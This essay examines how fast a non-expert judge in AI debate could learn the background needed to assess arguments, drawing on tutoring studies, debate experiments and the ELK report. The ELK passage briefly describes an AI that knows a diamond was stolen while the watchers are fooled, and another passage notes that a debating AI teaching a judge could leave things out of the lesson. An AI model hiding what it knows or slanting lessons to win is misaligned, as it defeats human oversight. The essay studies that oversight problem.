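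*Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* reports a similarly small spread in learning rates among more than 15,000 students who used the maths tutor MATHia. But Lee and colleagues found that the result depends on which attempts the model includes. When they kept only each student's first ten attempts at a component, the estimated spread more than doubled in the typical dataset, while the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed. One reason may be that many tutoring programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, so the long records come disproportionately from struggling students. Assuming that every judge will learn at the same speed is therefore unsafe, but the finding that people differ widely in starting knowledge looks much more solid.

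How fast people learn also depends a good deal on the material. In MATHia, the average gain per opportunity ranged from 0.16 to 0.48 on the model's scale across topics. Going from 65% to 80% would take about five opportunities at the lower rate and fewer than two at the higher.

*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of chemistry courses at American two-year colleges, found that students' learning rates were nearly independent of their earlier preparation in mathematics. Students with different preparation differed instead in how much they knew at the start. This is mildly encouraging for a judge who lacks a few prerequisites, since it suggests that the gaps may not slow learning much. But the students had all enrolled in college chemistry, so the result is weak evidence about someone who lacks nearly all the prerequisites.

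### A chain of a hundred components

Suppose a judge has to learn a chain of 100 components and each practice opportunity takes two minutes, feedback included. At 7.24 opportunities per component, the chain takes 724 opportunities, or about 24 hours. If the problems are harder and take five minutes each, the chain takes about 60 hours.

An accuracy of 80% is rather low, though. If a step in an argument uses five components and mistakes on them are independent, a judge at that level gets all five right only 33% of the time, compared with 77% for a judge at 95% accuracy. The table uses Koedinger's typical gain of 0.09 per opportunity to estimate how much practice the higher standard would take. Its last row is for a judge who starts at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing on questions with four answers.

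| Accuracy at start and end | Opportunities per component | 100 components, 2 minutes each | 100 components, 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% to 80% | 7.24 | 24 hours | 60 hours |
| 65% to 95% | 26 | 87 hours | 217 hours |
| 25% to 95% | 45 | 150 hours | 375 hours |

These numbers are rough and probably too low. They allow no time for revision, and they assume that gains continue at the same rate up to 95%, but Lee and colleagues found much smaller average gains in long sequences of practice. They also cover only the exercises, and a judge's time budget has to include the explanation that comes first. Skycak objects in *Critique of Paper* that Koedinger's method ignores what students learned from instruction before their first exercise. Someone who learned a lot from the explanation and someone who learned little could appear to have the same learning rate.

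An AI could at least write the exercises. Beauchesne and colleagues, of the company Campus AI, report that students using its AI-generated components and exercises needed a median of 7.22 opportunities to reach 80%, almost exactly Koedinger's figure. These are the company's own data, and the median student in the analysis practised only three components, so the study doesn't show that anyone can learn a long chain this way.

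A hundred components also cover little material. One of Koedinger's datasets, on primary-school children learning fractions, contains 194 of them. The engineering programme with a chain of fourteen courses would have far more. If each course had 200 components, which is a guess, the chain would have 2,800. With 26 practice opportunities per component, at two minutes each, the exercises alone would take more than 2,400 hours, or over a year of full-time work. A judge with a few weeks could perhaps learn a school topic properly, but could not learn the content of a degree.

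### The burden of knowledge

Prerequisite chains can also get longer as a field develops. Each generation of inventors then has more to learn before it can add anything new, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly. In a 2009 study of American patents, Jones found signs of both. Inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and becoming less likely to move between fields. They were also working in larger teams.

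Age at first patent measures learning time only indirectly, since it also depends on inventors' careers and on what companies choose to patent. A judge also has less to learn than an inventor, who has to reach the edge of a field, because the judge only needs what one argument uses.

Specialisation may be the bigger difficulty for oversight. The easiest way to save a judge time is to pick someone who already knows most of the chain, and judging by Koedinger's figures, this probably matters more than picking a fast learner. But as experts specialise, each knows a smaller part of the whole. If an argument combines algebraic geometry with particle physics, even the best available judge may know only one of the two subjects and need years to learn the other.

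## How far better teaching shortens the time

The estimate of more than 2,400 hours for a chain of fourteen courses is for a judge who learns at the pace of students using ordinary tutoring software. A judge with three working weeks has 120 hours, so teaching would have to be about twenty times faster to fit the chain into that time. For ordinary study, a factor of two or three is more realistic. Better teaching seems to have turned years into weeks in a few celebrated cases, but those involve practical jobs or pupils who already knew nearly everything they needed.

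### One-to-one tutoring

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that a personal tutor could raise a student's achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigma", enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the 98th percentile. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* recounts that Bloom took this as proof that most students could learn far more than they usually did. He challenged researchers to find a cheaper method that worked nearly as well.

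*The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984) relied on dissertations by two doctoral students, Anania and Burke, who compared tutoring with conventional classes of about thirty students and with classes of the same size that used mastery learning, in which regular tests show students what they still need to work on. Kurt VanLehn reviewed the research on tutoring in 2011 and found only two studies with an effect as large as Bloom's. His explanation, quoted on the blog Isegoria, is that only one of Bloom's six experiments gave each student their own tutor, and that the tutored students worked to a different standard of mastery from the classes. Part of Bloom's effect may therefore come from the difference in standards rather than from tutoring.

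VanLehn's own average for the gain from human tutors was 0.79 standard deviations, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. That would take an average student to about the 79th percentile. Software that responded to each step of a student's working averaged 0.76, while software that only marked final answers averaged 0.31. Software that also asked about the reasoning behind each step averaged only 0.40, according to VanLehn (2012), although many researchers had expected this closer questioning to help even more.

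*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) pooled 50 evaluations of computer tutors and found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations, but the gain depended greatly on whether students took a locally written test or a standardised one. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, found perhaps a small benefit in school mathematics. Students seem to gain most on the material the tutor directly covers. That could suit a judge, who only needs the concepts in one argument, but an AI that taught the judge while trying to win the argument would also choose what to leave out of the lesson.

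These figures show how much more students learned, not how much time they saved. A rough conversion is possible. Suppose ordinary teaching raises scores by $G$ standard deviations over a course, tutoring raises them by $G + d$ in the same time, and scores rise steadily. To match the tutor, ordinary teaching would need

$$\frac{G+d}{G} = 1 + \frac{d}{G}$$

times as long. If $G$ is 1, VanLehn's 0.79 gives a factor of about 1.8, and even Bloom's two sigma gives only 3. To get a factor of twenty from VanLehn's figure, $G$ would have to be about 0.04, which describes a course that teaches almost nothing. The formula is too pessimistic if progress slows as students improve, because ordinary teaching would then need longer still to catch up.

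Fletcher and Morrison (2014), in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, cite work that directly measured the time saved by software that let students move quickly through what they already knew. The software cut the time needed to reach a fixed standard by as much as a third, or a factor of 1.5.

### The Digital Tutor

The best-known case for a much larger reduction in learning time is the Digital Tutor, which Fletcher and Morrison studied. DARPA, the American defence research agency, built it to train new Navy recruits as IT technicians in 16 weeks. The developers auditioned technical experts and picked 24 who were also good at teaching one person at a time. These experts taught a trial version of the course, and the developers recorded the sessions and used them to design the software.

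The software set problems on real Navy computer systems, tracked how each student tried to solve them and prompted the student to explain what had happened. It rarely gave correct answers or direct hints. Students typically spent six hours a day on it and then two more in a study hall with a Navy instructor. After four weeks on an unfinished version, one group averaged 126 points on a knowledge test, compared with 96 for instructors at the Navy's IT school.

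For the final assessment, Fletcher and Morrison compared 12 graduates of the full course with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 working technicians. The technicians averaged 9.6 years' experience, and their commands had chosen them as especially capable.

| Test | Digital Tutor, 16 weeks | Classroom, 35 weeks | Working technicians, 9.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults solved, out of those attempted | 104 of 140 | 33 of 87 | 52 of 100 |
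| Harmful changes left behind, per fault attempted | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Knowledge test, out of about 350 | 271.5 | 164.0 | 132.1 |
| Security exercise, share of available points | 44% | 45% | 69% |

The recruits easily beat the technicians at finding faults. They did worse on security, but there were so few teams that the difference could be chance. The expert who was going to teach security had been called back to his command, and lectures replaced much of the tutoring. The groups did not differ reliably on a network design exercise. The knowledge test also suited people fresh from a course better than people who had spent years specialising in one part of a ship's systems.

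Participants worked on the faults in teams of three, so the main result rests on four teams from each group. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but twelve people are too few to show how well the course would work for others. In a somewhat reassuring follow-up, 97 military veterans, few with IT experience, completed an 18-week version. Six months later, all but one of those who had looked for IT work had found it, at a median salary typical of someone with three to five years' experience.

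Dividing 9.6 years by 16 weeks gives a factor of 31, more than the judge needs, but the technicians spent those years working on ships rather than studying. Most work on a ship is routine, and difficult faults may be rare. Software can present one difficult fault after another. Fletcher and Morrison describe an earlier Air Force program, Sherlock, in which 20 to 25 hours of training improved technicians' handling of rare and difficult faults about as much as four years on the job. Most of the time saved was presumably time between faults. A physics student who spends years on quantum mechanics is not waiting for examples, so a tutor has much less idle time to remove.

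The classroom course is a better comparison, because its students were also being taught full time. It lasted 2.2 times as long as the Digital Tutor and produced weaker graduates, so the Digital Tutor cut the time needed to reach the same level by a factor of more than 2.2, at least for the skills in the assessment. Fletcher and Morrison acknowledge that the two courses differed somewhat in content and aims.

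The skill was also narrow. The Digital Tutor prepared recruits for a known job, and the evaluators chose the test faults from a database of more than 20,000 reports of problems that Navy technicians had been unable to solve. Nobody tested whether the recruits could follow an argument in a neighbouring field. Even for this one job, the training took 640 hours (16 weeks at eight hours a day), more than five times the time the judge has. Building a similar tutor would also be difficult, because Matuschak, in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, finds too few design details in the published account.

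### Tutors that use language models

A language model can give a lesson on almost any subject without years of development. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues tested one on 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student took one lesson at home with the AI and another in a class built around discussion and problem-solving, in random order. They learned about twice as much from the AI, in a median of 49 minutes rather than the hour spent in class, which is roughly 2.4 times as much learning per minute.

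The students took the test straight after the lesson, so the result doesn't show what they remembered a month later. They were also already enrolled in the course and had its earlier material to build on. The instructors had put worked solutions into the AI's instructions, which kept its explanations accurate, but a judge ruling on an AI's argument may have nobody to do that. Even if the same gain held for the whole 2,400-hour chain, the judge would still need nearly 1,000 hours.

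In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues divided nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey into groups that practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, its users scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. The version with hints improved practice scores by 127%, but its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

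Many of the students with the ordinary chatbot had simply asked it for answers. A judge could make a similar mistake by following every step while the AI is there to explain it and confusing that with understanding. Practice with an AI is therefore weak evidence of what the judge has learned unless the judge also does some problems alone.

### What coaching adds in chess

Chess ratings can help show whether good teaching makes years of practice more productive. Among the 178 chess players in *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size*, the relationship between structured practice and performance was more than three times as strong when the practice was highly individualised and of high quality as when it was average in both respects.

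Burgoyne and colleagues found no such benefit from formal teaching in data from 377 chess players. Ericsson and Charness had suggested that serious study would be more effective with a skilled teacher's guidance. If so, each extra hour of study should go with a larger rise in rating among players who had taken more lessons. But letting the effect of study vary with private lessons, group lessons and chess books explained only another 0.2% of the variance in peak ratings, which could easily be chance. Lessons had a small effect of their own, about a third as large as that of serious chess activity.

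The two findings can both be true. Burgoyne and colleagues counted years of lessons, and a player can attend a weekly chess class for years without getting an exercise that suits them. An AI tutor could choose exercises much better than an average coach. But neither study assigned players to different kinds of teaching, and ambitious players may seek out both better coaches and better practice. The threefold figure also compares how well practice predicts performance, so it doesn't mean players with good coaching learn three times as fast.

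### Teaching grandmasters a new idea

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach some of AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

The researchers looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes when it evaluates a position. They defined a concept as a pattern in those numbers that distinguished AlphaZero's preferred line of play from weaker lines it had considered. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. The concepts had no names, and the researchers taught them to the players through puzzles, without trying to put them into words.

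Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later.

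The team's journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports that the players together matched AlphaZero's move on 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards, a rise from 25% to 47%. One player went from none to five out of twelve, while another improved only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

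The study is very small and has no comparison group, because every player received the lesson. Schut and colleagues accept that the first puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The scoring may have missed some learning, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else. Longer or more interactive lessons might have worked better, since the players had a fixed time to study and couldn't try out their own moves to see how AlphaZero would reply.

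The more important limit for a judge is that all four pupils were grandmasters, far above the master level that had taken Gobet and Campitelli's players thousands of hours to reach. They already had every human concept that AlphaZero's ideas built on, so the lessons tested only whether they could learn the last link in the chain. The researchers chose them partly for that reason, hoping the new ideas would be just within their reach. A beginner looking at the same puzzles would not know why a weakened king mattered or why giving up a queen was surprising.

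In *Different Presentations of a Mathematical Concept Can Support Learning in Complementary Ways*, Lampinen and McClelland taught adults an operation like adding hours on a clock, where the count starts again after a certain number. Some learned it through pictures and others through arithmetic, and all then went on to concepts that depend on it. Each presentation helped with different parts of the later material. Showing people both and explaining the connection improved some learners' results without taking extra time. An AI that knows which concepts come next could choose its first explanations to suit them. But the chain in this experiment was only a few concepts long, so it gives little evidence of how much time such choices would save over a chain of hundreds.

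### Whether people can keep up with an AI

Even very good teaching might not be enough if the AI keeps learning faster than its pupils. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, raised this problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people check on it through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the AI may know the diamond is gone while the people watching still see one. The report looks for a way to train the AI to tell them what it knows.

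One proposal is for the AI to help people improve their own understanding until they can see for themselves what has happened. The report's objection is that science may be a slower way of learning than gradient descent, the training process that repeatedly adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. People doing science have to form ideas, test them and explain them to one another, whereas gradient descent can improve a network's predictions without anyone explaining them. The AI could therefore learn faster than it can help people learn, and more training might widen the gap.

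The authors were looking for any plausible case in which a proposal would fail, not predicting that teaching will fail in general. The grandmasters' results suggest that people can learn at least some of what a network has picked up in training, but the grandmasters saw only a small selection of concepts. Schut and colleagues' filter for teachable concepts removed 97.6% of the candidates before the novelty test and the human study. Some of the removed candidates were probably familiar ideas or patterns that applied to only one position, so the figure doesn't mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. But the study leaves open how much a person could learn beyond the concepts the grandmasters saw.

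A good teacher may spare the pupil most of the work of discovery. Schut and colleagues also taught concepts to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. After 50 passes through a small set of well-chosen positions, it did as well on new examples of a concept as AlphaZero had done after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training. This result may not carry over to a human judge, because the pupil was a network of the same kind as its teacher and the researchers could adjust its internal numbers directly, which nobody can do with a person.

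The judge also doesn't have to learn everything the AI knows. Someone who wants to know whether the diamond is still in the vault might only need to learn that a picture is in front of the camera, which takes a few seconds to explain. The objection is strongest when the decisive fact involves concepts that people lack. If the thief used a technique that depends on unfamiliar physics, the judge may have to learn the whole prerequisite chain to understand the explanation.

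## What a judge needs to know, short of expertise

A judge doesn't have to become a physicist to rule on an argument about unfamiliar physics. The number of prerequisites the judge can skip depends on whether they have to check the whole argument, follow a dispute about part of it, or just decide whom to believe.

### Finding, checking, following and trusting

Suppose two chains of office-supply shops want to merge, and an economist argues that the merger would raise prices. She has found that prices are lower in towns with both chains than in towns with only one. She used regression, a statistical technique that estimates the effect of one factor while allowing for others. To find this argument, she had to know economics and statistics well enough to pick a good comparison from many bad ones, which takes long practice.

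Checking an argument takes less training than making it, because the expert who made it has already chosen the methods. But a judge still has to go through every step and ask, for example, whether this kind of regression suits the data. That requires understanding nearly every concept the argument uses and all the prerequisites for those concepts. The judge can skip the methods the expert considered and rejected, and most of the practice an expert needs.

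Now suppose the companies' own economist objects that rents happen to be lower in the towns with both chains, which would explain the lower prices. A judge can follow this dispute without being able to run a regression. They only need to know that rents affect prices and that a fair comparison has to allow for them. If the first economist replies that her regression already allowed for rents, the judge has to know roughly what that means, which is one step further back along the prerequisite chain. Debate's designers hope the judge will only need to follow disputes like this, and only for a few steps. But a judge who can follow disputes without being able to check arguments won't notice a flaw that neither side mentions.

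A judge may be able to decide which economist to believe without knowing any economics. The judge might ask who is paying each economist, whether their earlier predictions came true and what other economists think of them. The prerequisites are then facts about people and institutions, which can take as long to learn as economics.

### Passing as a physicist

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term interactional expertise for knowing a field well enough to discuss it with specialists without being able to do their work. Physics World's *spot the physicist* compares it to being fluent in the specialists' language. The best-known example is Collins himself, who has no physics degree but since 1972 has studied the physicists who look for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), Collins says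 he couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus, but thought he could still make reasonable technical judgments.

To test this, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions. Collins answered them, and so did a second physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers without names and tried to say which were from Collins. Seven couldn't tell, and two picked the wrong person.

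It had taken him a very long time to get that good. He did 22 interviews in the 1970s. Then, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he went to almost every conference and workshop in the field and spent more time with its physicists than with other sociologists. He was also doing his own research on the community, so someone who only wanted to learn the physics might have been quicker, but could hardly have done it in a few weeks.

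In 2015 Collins tried a larger version with eight new questions. The people answering included astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups marked each anonymous answer from 1 (doesn't know the physics) to 4 (knows it), so the highest possible total was 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from two social scientists new to the subject | Mark from Collins |
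|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |
| Three other physicists | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 | 11 |

The marking is more relevant to oversight than the answers are, because a judge has to assess what other people say. The social scientists who were new to the subject gave everyone about the same mark. Collins marked the specialists ten points above the other physicists, much as the specialists themselves did.

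The other physicists had already learned most of the physics that a prerequisite graph would list, and one had sat on committees that reviewed papers in the field. Yet the specialists marked them only two points above the social scientists. An ordinary physics education evidently leaves out much of what Collins had picked up in conversation.

These results come from a handful of people. Collins also had two physicists from another university mark the answers, and they disagreed. One gave everybody nearly equal marks, while the other gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19, which would put him with the outsiders. Collins finds that puzzling and wonders whether the marker was responding to style.

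Some philosophers doubt that anyone can understand a practice just by talking about it. In Collins's account, the argument began in 1967, when Hubert Dreyfus claimed that computers would never have human-like intelligence without bodies. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was severely disabled from birth but became entirely fluent through conversation. Evan Selinger and others answered that even Madeleine could draw on having a body with a front and a back. Collins thinks that nobody could talk about tennis unless some people played it, but that someone who doesn't play can learn the talk, and what it means, from those who do.

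He supports this with games in which blind people pretend to be sighted and sighted people pretend to be blind. The blind players do much better because they have spent their lives among people who talk about seeing. This is good evidence that conversation can replace practice, though it takes a great deal of conversation.

A more serious objection for oversight is that nobody in these tests was trying to mislead Collins. He answered and marked short questions about how detectors work. Being able to talk like a physicist may not be enough to find a flaw that someone wants to hide in a long argument.

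Collins's knowledge also went out of date. One question in 2015 was why a future detector should be underground. He thought the main reason was that wind changes the density of the air, and the air's gravity then pulls unevenly on the detector's mirrors. That had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins thought at first that he was right and the physicists were wrong. A judge who learned a subject a few years ago could rule against the honest debater in the same way.

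### Reputations

Joe Weber's claims to have detected gravitational waves had been controversial since Collins's first interviews. In 1996 Weber published a paper linking the waves to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked physicists about it, he found that he was the only one who had read it. Weber had so little credibility left that they ignored him. The paper looked respectable to an outsider, and almost twenty years later it passed the screening software at the main preprint server for physics.

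Collins calls this skill domain-specific discrimination, and it is the part of his expertise he most feels he has lost. He could fill a technical gap with a phone call, but getting to know a community's strengths and biases takes years. He kept 104 emails from the first two days after the first detection of gravitational waves in 2015. They came from 45 people, and he knew only about 20 of them even roughly.

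This skill helps very little in an AI debate. If the debaters are two copies of one model, neither has a better record than the other. Outsiders who can't assess scientists themselves can fall back on the opinion of mainstream institutions, as Collins recommends to policymakers. That works only if somebody in those institutions can assess the argument, and perhaps nobody can when it comes from a very capable AI.

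### Judges who took an economics course

American judges in antitrust cases often have to choose between opposing economists, though few judges are economists themselves. Starting in 1976, the Law and Economics Center, now at George Mason University, offered federal judges a course of two and a half weeks, or about 100 hours at an ordinary working pace. Its teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, but the content was basic. One instructor said it taught how competitive markets work and how to calculate what future money is worth today.

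Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, studied which of 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006 were appealed. They called a case complex if the judge's opinion used at least one of 14 terms, such as "regression", "economist" or "expert report". This measure is crude, since an opinion can mention an expert report in passing, but their informal reading of the decisions suggested that it worked fairly well.

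Parties appealed 50.5% of the complex decisions and 26.2% of the simple ones. They appealed 22.7% of decisions by judges who had taken the course and 35.5% of decisions by judges who hadn't. Both gaps are misleadingly large because the sample includes 73 decisions by administrative judges at the Federal Trade Commission, where appeals go to the commission itself. Parties appealed 92% of those decisions, most of which were in complex cases, and none of the judges had taken the course.

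The fairer comparison uses only the 641 decisions from federal district courts and adjusts for the year, the region, the kind of case and who brought it. Complex decisions were 9.6 percentage points more likely to be appealed than simple ones. In simple cases, judges who had taken the course were appealed 9.5 points less often, although this result passes only the loosest of the usual tests for chance. In complex cases, they were appealed an estimated 8 points more often, a difference well within the range of chance.

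Baye and Wright conclude that basic economics helps judges with simple cases but not with complex ones. Their figures for complex cases are too imprecise to establish this, since they are compatible with a benefit of ten points, as large as the one in simple cases. The conclusion does fit the idea of a prerequisite chain well, because a judge who has learned how markets set prices still can't assess a dispute about a regression.

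Using appeals to measure a judge's mistakes makes some sense, because an appeal costs money and parties in these cases often have economists who can tell them whether the judge got the economics wrong. An appeal therefore suggests that someone well informed saw a mistake, or at least thought a higher court might see one, but it doesn't show that the judge was wrong. Companies also appeal because a lot of money is at stake or because they think the judge misread the law, and the study couldn't measure those reasons directly. Some losing parties settle instead of appealing, so some mistakes may not be counted. The judges also chose to take the course, so they may already have been more careful or curious than those who didn't.

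Reversals by higher courts are also an imperfect measure, because the judges on those courts may not have understood the economics either. Those courts overturned 13.6% of the appealed decisions by trained judges, compared with 23.7% for other judges, but the 13.6% is only three decisions out of 22.

Experience doesn't seem to have replaced training. Judges who had written more antitrust opinions faced about as many appeals as those who had written fewer, though most had written hardly any. Baye and Wright cite a survey of 42 antitrust economists, who explain economic issues to judges for a living. Only 24% of them said that judges usually understand those issues.

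### Judges who hadn't read the story

The courts are useful evidence partly because the judges in the best-known debate experiments, by Michael and his co-authors, only had to learn what was in a story. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers, describes this gap in knowledge as a substitute for a real difference in expertise, which is hard to build a repeatable test around. The stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and the debaters could show the judge quotations guaranteed to be genuine.

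The judge lacked information rather than knowledge, and could have filled the gap by reading for well under a working day. Anyone who reads English can understand a quotation from a story, but a quotation from a physics paper wouldn't help a judge who doesn't know what the words mean. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) warns that success may not carry over from tasks that need no special expertise, or that are hard only because somebody has withheld information.

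Researchers at New York University built a harder test for this reason. Bowman writes in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that they wanted questions on which even careful people with good resources would have to rely on the debaters. David Rein and colleagues released the resulting test, GPQA, in 2023. People with PhD-level training in biology, chemistry or physics wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same subfields confirmed that they could answer them. People from other scientific and technical fields found the questions difficult even with access to Google and tens of minutes for each.

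Those people presumably already knew a fair amount of science, so a beginner would have had even more to learn. Bowman attributes the difficulty partly to hard concepts and partly to know-how that specialists don't usually write down, which seems similar to what Collins learned over coffee. But the people tested on GPQA had to find the answers themselves, so we can't infer much from their results about whether they could judge correctly after hearing two specialists argue. In 2023 GPT-4 with web search got only 39% of the questions right, and Bowman expected a full test with AI debaters to wait for better models. Models have improved enormously since then, so the human judge is now the weaker part of such a test.

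In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made an early attempt to test other kinds of gap. They ran debates on nine sets of questions. In some, only the debaters could see an article that contained the answer. In others, which covered mathematics, coding, logic and GPQA's science questions, debaters and judge had the same information but the debaters were more capable. Debate clearly helped when there was a hidden article, but otherwise it did little or no better than having the judge answer alone.

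Their judges were all language models, and a weak model is a poor substitute for a person who lacks a chain of prerequisites. The model has probably read plenty of physics but reasons badly about it, whereas a lawyer or a carpenter may reason very well but know no physics. Debate might therefore work better or worse with human judges than these poor results suggest, and only tests on people could settle which.

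### Tests on people since 2025

Some of the newer human experiments concern facts more than concepts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time with the help of a debate. In Carro's experiments on little-known technologies, debate raised accuracy to 57.6%, but Carro and colleagues call the task structurally simple. It was hard because the content was unfamiliar, and judges didn't have to follow reasoning with many steps.

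One of those experiments did test whether judges had learned something they could use elsewhere. After reading a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges got 58.4% of these related questions right. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, since judges did about as well on these questions as on the claims they had seen debated, but 58.4% is not reliably better than chance.

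The judges had some sense of when they had understood. Across the debates that Carro and colleagues pooled, 61.3% of rulings were right, compared with 75% of those in which the judge reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Judges were that confident in only 27.6% of rulings. A developer could keep those rulings and discard the rest, but this would fail on any subject where learning a little makes people overconfident.

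*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a lack of background knowledge. It used two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's first answer was right exactly 75% of the time, and they told participants that it was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people started at 55% accuracy, barely above guessing, and reached 71% after chatting with the AI for about seven minutes per question. They would have done better by accepting its first answer every time. Half of them had also read an AI-written argument for each side before the chat. Reading the arguments made no significant difference overall, but in a follow-up analysis, those who had read them were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had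 seen a similar pattern with AI judges.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the AI's first answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. People can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, so this kind of checking has almost no prerequisites. The researchers expect it to fail, however, against a model that is wrong but consistent.

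The second study gave people more time. Each of 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each to research the AI's answer online. Some questions needed very little background. One asked which of two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral was better, and the two differed by a single verb that participants could look up. Even so, the freelancers' final accuracy was 74%, or 73% for those who also had a list of research questions written by the AI, so neither group beat the AI's 75%. Their research also made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. In 20 minutes, they seem to have found material that appeared to support the AI, but not to have learned enough law or medicine to spot its mistakes.

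## Breaking a concept into separately taught lemmas

A judge can't learn contract law or medicine in twenty minutes, but may be able to learn the two or three terms in a single disputed claim. An AI can therefore divide its argument so that the judge needs little background for any one claim. In the merger case, the first economist's regression involves a lot of statistics, but her argument depends on only one finding from it, that among towns with similar rents, prices are lower where both chains have shops. A judge can understand that finding without knowing how a regression works.

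### The procedure

For an argument that uses an unfamiliar concept, the AI and the judge would go through five steps.

1. The AI lists what the argument requires of the concept. The merger argument requires a comparison of prices that allows for rents.
2. It writes each requirement as a lemma, using as few unfamiliar terms as possible.
3. It teaches the judge only the terms in those lemmas.
4. The judge treats everything else about the concept as a black box.
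5. If an opponent challenges a lemma, the AI opens that box and goes through the same steps for whatever is inside.

If the companies' economist says the rent figures are ten years out of date, the fifth step applies, and the judge has to learn where the figures came from. The judge learns how the regression handled rents only if someone objects to the method.

Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, describe nearly the same routine for mathematicians working on a long proof. The mathematicians pick a target, write down the properties it should have, break it into simpler parts, and do the same with each part. Commelin and Topaz borrow the term "abstraction boundary" from software engineering for the line between how a thing behaves and how it works inside.

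Splitting a concept into parts saves the judge time only if each part involves a lot of work and has a short result. A surveyor may spend all day on a roof, but the person buying the house needs only the conclusion that it will last ten years. If the buyer had to go through every measurement to use that conclusion, hiring the surveyor would save little time. A good split hides complexity by letting the judge use each part's result in the rest of the argument without going through the work behind it.

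The argument also can use only the properties the judge has learned. Commelin and Topaz complain that mathematicians sometimes cite the proof of a lemma instead of the lemma itself, because the proof establishes something stronger. A judge who had learned only the lemma could not follow that step, so the AI would have to state the stronger result as a separate lemma.

### A proof in seven claims

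A short proof in linear algebra shows how much a judge can skip. The theorem is that no operator $T$ on seven-dimensional real space makes $T^2+T+I$ nilpotent.

A vector in this space is a list of seven real numbers. To add two vectors, you add them entry by entry, and to multiply a vector by a number, you multiply every entry. An operator is a rule that turns each vector into a vector. It must turn the sum of two vectors into the sum of their outputs, and multiplying the input by a number must multiply the output by the same number. If $T$ is an operator, $T^2$ means applying $T$ twice, and $I$ is the operator that leaves every vector unchanged, so $T^2+T+I$ turns a vector $v$ into $T(Tv) + Tv + v$.

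An operator is nilpotent if applying it some fixed number of times turns every vector into the zero vector. For vectors with seven entries, one example is the operator that moves each entry one place to the right, drops the last entry and puts a zero at the front. Applying it seven times leaves only zeros.

The proof also uses eigenvectors. An eigenvector of $T$ is a vector other than zero that $T$ simply multiplies by some number $\lambda$, and that number is its eigenvalue. The idea is to show that $T^2+T+I$ multiplies one particular vector by a positive number. However many times you apply it, that vector never becomes zero, so the operator can't be nilpotent. An AI could divide the proof into seven claims:

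1. $T$ has a real eigenvalue $\lambda$ with an eigenvector $v$, and $v$ is not zero.
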